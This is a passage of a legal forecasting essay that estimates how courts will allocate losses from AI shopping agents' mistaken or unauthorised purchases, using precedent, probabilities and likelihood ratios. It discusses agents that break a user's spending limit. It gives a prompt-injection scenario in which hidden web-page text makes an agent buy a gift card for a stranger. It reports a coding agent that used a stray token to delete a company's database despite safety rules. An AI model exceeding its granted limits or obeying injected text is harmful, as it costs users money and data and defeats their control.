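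The telegraph cases offer a rough starting point. Excluding doubtful precedents, six American courts held the sender to a garbled message and three did not, or 67% in the merchant's favour. The two analogies give a similar figure. If the judge treats the agent as a tool, the purchase binds the user perhaps 90% of the time. If the judge compares it to a human representative, the airline has to show apparent authority, and an airline that saw only a card number and a name might succeed 40% of the time. Assuming a 70% chance that the judge chooses the tool analogy, the overall probability that the purchase binds the user is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40%, or 75%.

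If the merchant knew about the limit, the chance that the purchase binds the user falls to about 25%, because an airline that received a signed $400 mandate and sold the $1,400 ticket anyway would probably lose under either analogy.

### Customer against bank

The nearest case is *Martin v. American Express*, where a cardholder owed everything his associate had charged, even though the associate had ignored his spending limit. A user who gives an AI agent a card and tells it to spend no more than $400 is in much the same position.

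However, Martin's associate was a person, and the case involved a credit card. For debit cards, Regulation E favours the bank under either analogy, so this forecast hardly depends on which one the judge chooses.

New York judges in the early 1980s often sided with customers over the bank's machine, but Dorothy Judd, one of those customers, denied having anything to do with the withdrawals. The user in this dispute admits having set the agent to work, so the judge doesn't have to choose between a person's word and a printout. A bank could still lose if the judge accepted that approving an agent in general is different from approving a particular charge. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents' payments to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits. The bank's chance of winning is nearer 70% for a credit card, because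 it has to prove authority and has no exception to rely on.

### User against provider

In *Primrose*, the closest case, the Supreme Court upheld Western Union's limit on its liability because the customer could have paid slightly more for a safer service. A provider can make the same argument if its app has a setting that asks the user to approve each purchase. The provider's argument is stronger than Western Union's because the setting is usually free.

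But Primrose was a merchant who could have insured against the loss, which consumers often can't do. Checking every purchase also defeats the point of an agent that the provider advertised as hands-free. Many state courts refused to enforce Western Union's clause when its own staff had been careless, and state courts will decide most of these claims.

Judges can refuse to enforce a term they find unconscionable, meaning grossly one-sided and forced on the weaker party. California's highest court held in April 2025 that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury but can limit them for an ordinary breach, which a wrong ticket looks more like. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit thinks courts may closely examine disclaimers by a company that designed or controlled the agent, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm* (2026). The firm adds that contracts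 between a provider and the businesses using its software do not bind consumers. That helps a shopper who never dealt with the provider, but not one who clicked "I agree" in its app.

The 60% estimate that a court will enforce the provider's liability limit is for a consumer whose agent made a careless mistake. The chance is closer to 35% if the provider had advertised that its agent never goes over budget, because the user could sue over the advertisement under state consumer law, and a company usually can't remove that right in its terms. The chance is about 80% for a business customer with its own lawyers. Even if the court doesn't enforce the limit, the user still has to prove that the provider broke a promise or was careless.

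### A merchant's software sells at an absurd price

*Donovan v. RRL Corp.*, decided by California's highest court in 2001, is a better guide for American shops than *Quoine*. A newspaper mistakenly advertised a used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995, and a customer tried to buy it at that price. The court held that the advertisement was an offer and that the customer had accepted it, forming a contract. But it let the dealer cancel, even though the buyer had no reason to suspect an error, because the dealer had made an honest mistake and enforcing the price would have been unconscionable.

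That error was about a third of the price. An airline that sells a $1,400 seat for $14 has a much stronger claim to cancel, and American regulators already allow airlines to cancel mistaken fares. The buyer's use of an AI agent changes little, since the court can decide whether the price was unconscionable without deciding what the software knew. If the judge asks what the buyer's side should have known, Ayres and Balkin's objective standard also supports the airline, because any reasonable person would suspect that a $14 fare was a mistake.

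The main difference is that a newspaper made the error in *Donovan*, while the airline's own software would have set the fare. A judge might be less forgiving of a company that chose to let software set prices without a minimum. The exchange lost *Quoine* partly for this kind of reason, but the traders there were professionals who had agreed that orders were irreversible. The airline's chances also fall quickly as the price becomes more believable. If its software sold the $1,400 seat for $900, the passenger could reasonably take it for a sale, and the airline would have about a 25% chance of cancelling. In *Moffatt*, the airline had to honour an offer that was wrong but believable.

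### Customer against bank over a hijacked agent

In *Ognibene*, Citibank had to refund a customer whom a thief had tricked at a cash machine. If text hidden in a web page makes an agent buy a $1,400 gift card for a stranger, the customer has likewise been robbed through a system they were using normally.

The important difference is that Ognibene handed over the card but not the code, whereas an AI agent's user usually hands over everything needed to pay. In the agent's case, the stranger also deceived the software rather than the user. The bank may argue that it received a valid order through a channel the user had opened.

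The tool analogy helps the customer in this dispute, because the stranger then resembles a hacker paying with someone else's phone. If the judge accepts it, the customer would win perhaps 75% of the time. If the judge instead sees the provider as a representative, the furnishing exception applies and the customer's chance is about 25%. The formula puts the customer's overall chance at 60%.

Since banks have reason to settle the claims they expect to lose, customers would probably receive refunds more often than the forecast suggests.

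### An arbitration clause that only the agent saw

In *Meyer v. Uber*, the court held that a customer was bound by terms because a clear notice of them appeared beside the sign-up button, even though he said he had not seen it. Agent transactions differ because Spencer Meyer had the screen in front of him, while a user whose agent signs up for a subscription may never see the page.

The seller has two good answers. The first comes from the model statute on electronic transactions. Connecticut's version, which Ayres and Balkin quote, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if nobody reviewed their actions "or the resulting terms and agreements". The drafters thus expected people to end up with terms they had not read, although the statute leaves ordinary contract law to decide which terms those are. The second answer comes from agency law. Permission to do a task includes permission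 for steps "necessary or incidental" to it, and it is hard to buy anything online without accepting the seller's terms.

Judges who protect consumers from hidden terms may still resist enforcing an arbitration clause that an agent accepted. The Ninth Circuit's test depends on what a reasonable internet user would notice, and a judge could hold that showing terms to software does not give a person notice of them. A user who rejects the whole purchase can also argue that no agreement was ever formed, a question that judges rather than arbitrators normally decide. But a user who wants to keep the subscription and sue over its price will struggle to reject the clause while accepting the rest of the contract.

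The 65% estimate assumes a button marked "I agree" or a notice as clear as Uber's. If the page is as confusing as ClassPass's, the seller's chance drops to about 35%. The forecast does not cover the arbitration clause in the provider's own terms. Users normally accept that clause themselves when signing up, so courts would enforce it about as often as any other click-wrap term.

### How well anyone can predict a ruling

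The best-known attempt to predict judgments by computer is a model of the US Supreme Court that the legal scholars Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman published in 2017. It was trained on records of the Court's past cases, including the subject of each dispute, the court it came from and how each justice had voted. To predict each year's decisions, the model used only information available beforehand. Across about 28,000 cases over nearly two centuries, it correctly predicted 70.2% of outcomes and 71.9% of the justices' individual votes.

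That is less impressive than it sounds, because the Court usually takes a case to overturn the decision below. In recent decades, someone who always guessed "reversed" would have been right about two thirds of the time. Over the last century, the model beat a well-chosen simple rule of this kind by nearly five percentage points. Legal experts did worse than an earlier statistical model in a contest to predict the results of the Court's 2002 term, getting 59% right compared with the model's 75%.

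These models worked because the same nine justices cast recorded votes in thousands of cases. Nobody yet knows which judge will hear the first dispute over an AI agent's purchase, and that judge has probably never considered the question it raises.

AI forecasters do not need thousands of similar cases, because they can reason from whatever evidence is available. The Forecasting Research Institute continually tests them on questions about future events, most of them unrelated to law. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Perfect forecasts score 0, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, and 0.101 for the best AI model, GPT-4.5. It projected that AI would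 catch up around November 2026, but models have improved so much since the report that the best may already have done so.

Most legal tests of AI models have asked them to decide cases, not to predict what judges will do. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) lists several from 2025 and 2026, including two by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran. In the 2025 test, GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, while human judges given the same case had done roughly the opposite. In the 2026 test, GPT-5 applied the correct legal rule every time, while federal judges had done so only about half the time. But Jonathan Choi found in 2025 that answers to legal questions varied with the wording of the prompt and the choice of model.

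Posner and Saran's results matter for forecasting because a system that always finds the legally correct answer will mispredict judges who don't. A traveller who lost $1,400 because software ignored a plain instruction is a more sympathetic party than an airline. If judges cared only about doctrine, the estimate that the merchant wins against the user would be higher than 75%.

The six forecasts should be easy to beat. If the probabilities are right, about four of the six likelier outcomes should happen (0.75 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.85 + 0.60 + 0.65 = 4.25). The expected Brier score is about 0.20, not far below the 0.25 from assigning 50% to every outcome. If the six rulings were also independent, the chance of getting all of them right would be 12%.

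The forecasts are not independent, because two of them depend on courts comparing an AI agent to a tool. If the first appeals court to face the question compares the agent to a human representative instead, and other judges follow it, the merchant's chance of winning against the user falls from 75% to 40%, and the hijacked customer's chance of winning against the bank falls from 60% to 25%.

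## Early signs of which way the law is going

Anyone who uses the forecasts for agent purchases after December 2026 will have to adjust them as courts, officials and companies act. The adjustment should be large for some events and almost zero for others, including some that make the news.

### How far one event should move a forecast

There is about a 60% chance that a court will enforce a provider's liability limit against a consumer. If the court doesn't enforce it, the consumer must still prove that the provider was careless or broke a promise. If consumers can prove this three times in four, the overall chance that the provider bears the loss is about 30%.

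Suppose an appeals court refuses to enforce an AI company's liability limit in a different kind of dispute, such as one over a chatbot's bad advice. Suppose also that this ruling is three times as likely if providers will end up bearing the loss as it is if they won't. Out of 100 possible futures, providers bear the loss in 30. If the ruling comes in 60% of those 30 and 20% of the other 70, it comes in 18 + 14 = 32 futures. Providers bear the loss in 18 of those 32, or 56%.

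Multiplying the odds is a quicker way to update the estimate. A 30% estimate is odds of 30 to 70, and multiplying by three gives 90 to 70, or 56% (90 ÷ 160). If the ruling could have come and didn't, 68 of the same 100 futures remain, and the predicted outcome happens in 12 of them, so the estimate should drop to 18%.

Each ratio in the table is the chance of an event if the forecast comes true, divided by its chance if the forecast does not. The ratios are judgements. An event that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the forecast, however many articles discuss it. Each ratio applies to its event in isolation, so two events with the same cause should not both count in full.

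| Event | Forecast it moves | Ratio | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's lawsuit over a disowned purchase becomes public by mid-2027 | Merits ruling on one by the end of 2027 | 3 | 12% to 29% |
| A trial judge lets a consumer's claim proceed despite the provider's liability limit | The limit holds | 0.67 | 60% to 50% |
| A judge orders a provider to hand over an agent's logs | The provider bears the loss | 1.3 | 30% to 36% |
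| A second appeals court adopts the "tool" reasoning | The purchase binds the user | 1.3 | 75% to 80% |
| A second appeals court rejects it | The purchase binds the user | 0.6 | 75% to 64% |
| The federal consumer finance regulator proposes a rule on agents' payments | Binding federal rule or statute by the end of 2028 | 5 | 10% to 36% |
| A state sues a provider whose agents broke an advertised spending limit | The provider bears the loss | 2 | 30% to 46% |
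| The Uniform Law Commission approves a model act on agents' authority | User against merchant settled by the end of 2032 | 2 | 15% to 26% |
| A card network creates a dispute code for purchases outside instructions | Merits ruling by the end of 2027 | 0.5 | 12% to 6% |
| Insurers exclude agents' purchases from providers' policies | The provider bears the loss | 1.2 | 30% to 34% |
| A large AI provider promises refunds | The provider bears the loss | 1.2 | 30% to 34% |
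| Large merchants' terms make users answer for their agents | The purchase binds the user | 1.3 | 75% to 80% |

### Signs from the courts

A complaint's description of the agent shows which analogy the lawyers expect to work. Amazon described Comet as Perplexity's intruder, and Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) notes Amazon's allegation that it could not tell the agent from a human shopper. In its suit against OpenAI, California objects to the testing of a dangerous product. In a class action described in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI faces class action lawsuit over AI robo calls and texts* (2026), a Virginia consumer accuses OpenAI and the communications company Twilio of supplying tools that they knew or should have known a customer was using for illegal marketing calls.

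As reported, none of these suits depends on treating the software as somebody's representative. They challenge the company's own conduct, which a judge can assess without deciding who the agent's actions should be attributed to. That is weak evidence for the tool analogy, since plaintiffs choose descriptions that suit their claims. A complaint from a user who disowns a purchase would matter more, mainly for forecasting when courts will rule, but none seems to be public.

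When a provider asks a judge to dismiss a case because of its terms, the ruling will bear on the liability limit, but the nearest disputes are about other things. *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that a user consented to data sharing by accepting its privacy policy when she opened an account. *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (Daily Journal, 2026) describes a California business owner who claims to have relied on defective confidentiality agreements that ChatGPT produced. The second case is closer to the $1,400 ticket because the customer blames the provider for poor work and says it oversold the service.

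A court's refusal to dismiss would justify only a small change to the forecast, because judges often wait for evidence before deciding whether a term is unconscionable.

An agent's logs could prove that it ignored the $400 limit, but no judge has yet had reason to order a provider to produce them in such a dispute. An order would help the user prove the case, but it would also give the provider a reason to settle before anyone saw the logs. The provider would therefore be more likely to pay, and a court would probably be less likely to publish a ruling.

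As of December 2026, no second federal appeals court appears to have ruled on how the hacking statute applies to AI agents. If one agreed with the Ninth Circuit, the forecast for the user's dispute with the merchant would change only slightly, because the statute is not about who agreed to a price. If one disagreed, the forecast would change more. The tool analogy also supports the hijacked customer's claim against the bank, so the forecast for that claim would move in the same direction.

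Amazon's amended complaint now seems to have passed its first test. *Amazon Ruling Gives Online Retailers a Boost Against AI Shoppers*, posted by the privacy group EPIC on 3 December, quotes EPIC lawyer Megan Iorio calling a decision to allow the anti-hacking claims "dangerous". That decision is probably the trial court's ruling on the complaint Amazon filed in September. If so, the judge may have decided only that the conduct Amazon newly alleges would be illegal if proven. The decision makes another appeal on the tool reasoning more likely, but it doesn't change the forecasts about purchases.

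### Signs from officials

The official commentary on Regulation E explains how the rules on debit cards and bank transfers apply to particular situations. A new example in the commentary could nearly settle both debit card forecasts by stating whether a customer who sets up an agent has furnished the card to another person. Chargeflow (2026), a company that sells software for fighting chargebacks, found no rule or guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) on AI agents under Regulation E or Regulation Z as of November. Britain's Treasury, by contrast, has consulted on agents' payments.

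The CFPB has been moving the other way. Its *Semi-Annual Report, Spring 2025* (2025) records that the bureau withdrew nearly 70 guidance documents and more than a dozen final and proposed rules. One rescinded document covered lenders that use AI to refuse credit, according to NCLC (2026), a consumer law group. Payments Dive reported that in January 2025, days before a change of president, the bureau proposed an interpretation that would have reinforced customers' rights over newer digital payments. The bureau never finalized it.

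In April 2026 three bank regulators jointly replaced their guidance on how banks should check the computer models they rely on, the first overhaul in fifteen years. Backbase's *AI in banking* reports that the new guidance expressly excludes generative and agentic AI. Even a proposal from the CFPB would therefore be a surprise, which is why it has the highest ratio in the table.

State attorneys general have been far more active. In February 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was setting up an AI accountability programme and investigating Elon Musk's company xAI over sexualised images (Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026)). On 1 June Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT as safe even though it gave dangerous advice (EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). Bonta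 sued OpenAI in November.

Neither state's suit is about a purchase, so neither should change the forecasts much yet. But both rely partly on consumer protection law. California's claim covers misleading statements as well as the hack, according to the California Department of Justice's *Consumer Protection* page. A similar state suit over an agent that broke an advertised spending limit would be a strong sign of which way the law is going, because the provider's terms do not bind a state.

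The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, has given a mixed signal. On 25 September 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He added that when companies claimed a system was out of control, the records later showed that it had followed someone's instructions. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts that claim with an incident from the spring. A coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, was given written safety rules, but it found a password-like token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's main database in about nine seconds.

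Ferguson's remarks are not law, and they help the provider less than they seem to. As a commissioner in 2024, he opposed a case against the AI writing service Rytr, arguing that a company should not be liable merely because customers could misuse its technology. The same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its AI could do. His position should give some comfort to a provider that made no promises, but not to one that advertised a strict spending limit.

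The Uniform Law Commission, which drafted the model statute on electronic transactions, does not appear to have published a draft on AI agents' authority. Such a draft would be a useful sign, because states adopted the electronic transactions statute quickly. The American Law Institute, the body of judges, professors and lawyers that writes the Restatements, has been working since 2024 on principles of civil liability for AI, but that project is mainly about harm rather than contracts. A more direct sign would be a change to the institute's comment that computer programs are "instrumentalities" of their users, since judges who treat AI agents as tools are likely to quote it.

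### Signs from companies

Companies' choices are better evidence of how many disputes will reach a judge than of who would win. Goodwin reports that Visa and Mastercard have both issued rules or guidance on agents, partly to slow adoption and to make users define precisely what they are delegating. Banks label each chargeback with a dispute code that gives the reason for it, and there does not yet seem to be a separate code for a purchase that broke the user's instruction. If one appeared, more users would get their money back and fewer would sue, so the chance of a ruling by the end of 2027 would fall.

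Since January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies mostly cover injury and property damage, so the exclusions are weak evidence of how insurers expect courts to decide disputes over agents' mistaken purchases. An exclusion for agents' transactions in the policies that cover technology companies against customers' claims would be better evidence that insurers expect providers to lose.

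The main refund scheme for agent errors still comes from a card issuer, American Express, which has promised to cover some of them. No large AI provider seems to have matched it. If one did, the reason could be that its lawyers expect to lose in court, or that shoppers won't trust an agent without a guarantee. A public promise would also give users grounds to sue if the provider broke it.

Terms of service are changing fastest. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay in the public parts of its store, and United Airlines has banned agents. When Amazon blocked Meta's assistant Muse in September, an Amazon spokesperson said such tools should respect a seller's decision not to take part, just as food delivery apps must respect a restaurant's. Constantin reports that Meta had refused to remove Amazon from Muse, but the companies are also business partners, which makes a private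 deal more likely than a court judgment.

A ban on agents changes the purchase forecast very little. A term making customers responsible for whatever their agents order would change it more, although the merchant would still need to show that the customer agreed to it. Rules that make agents identify themselves could eventually work against merchants, because a seller that knows it is dealing with software may find it harder to ignore a signed spending limit.

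### Signs that mislead

Settlements are the easiest sign to misread, because a provider that was certain to win might still refund a $1,400 ticket to save legal costs. A default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant never responds, is no better a guide, since nobody has argued the other side. *Moffatt* had a milder version of this problem, because Air Canada took part but offered almost no evidence.

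Preliminary rulings deserve some weight, but less than they usually get. PYMNTS's *Amazon Injunction Could Change the Future of Agentic Commerce* treated the March order against Perplexity as drawing a distinction that could matter well beyond the case. The appeals court cancelled the order five months later. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* had already doubted Amazon's claims because Congress did not design the hacking statute for disputes over a website's terms. In this case, that argument about the statute was a better guide than the first judge's order.

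Some commentators then overstated the August decision in the other direction. Rijo wrote that retailers now face agent traffic that "no statute lets them bar". As McCarthy explained, the panel had decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the facts presented, and it sent the case back. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* was more accurate. Four months later, the anti-hacking claims appear to be viable again.

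Counting early rulings in the telegraph disputes would have badly misled a forecaster, because many courts rejected the liability limits that the Supreme Court enforced for interstate messages in 1921. The better sign was that Western Union's form let customers choose between a cheap, risky message and a more expensive, safer one, an arrangement Congress later allowed. A provider that sells a cheaper agent without purchase protection and a more expensive one with it would be copying that arrangement, but without a federal rate law to support it.

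Early rulings on click-wrap agreements were more reliable guides to later ones. *ProCD* and the preliminary order for Hotmail both pointed towards enforcing terms that a user accepts by clicking "I agree", and courts went on to do so. Rulings on less explicit sign-up screens, such as ClassPass's, were poor guides because each depended on small details of the page. An early ruling on an AI agent that depends on the exact wording of one user's instruction should likewise have a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning that it should barely change the forecast.
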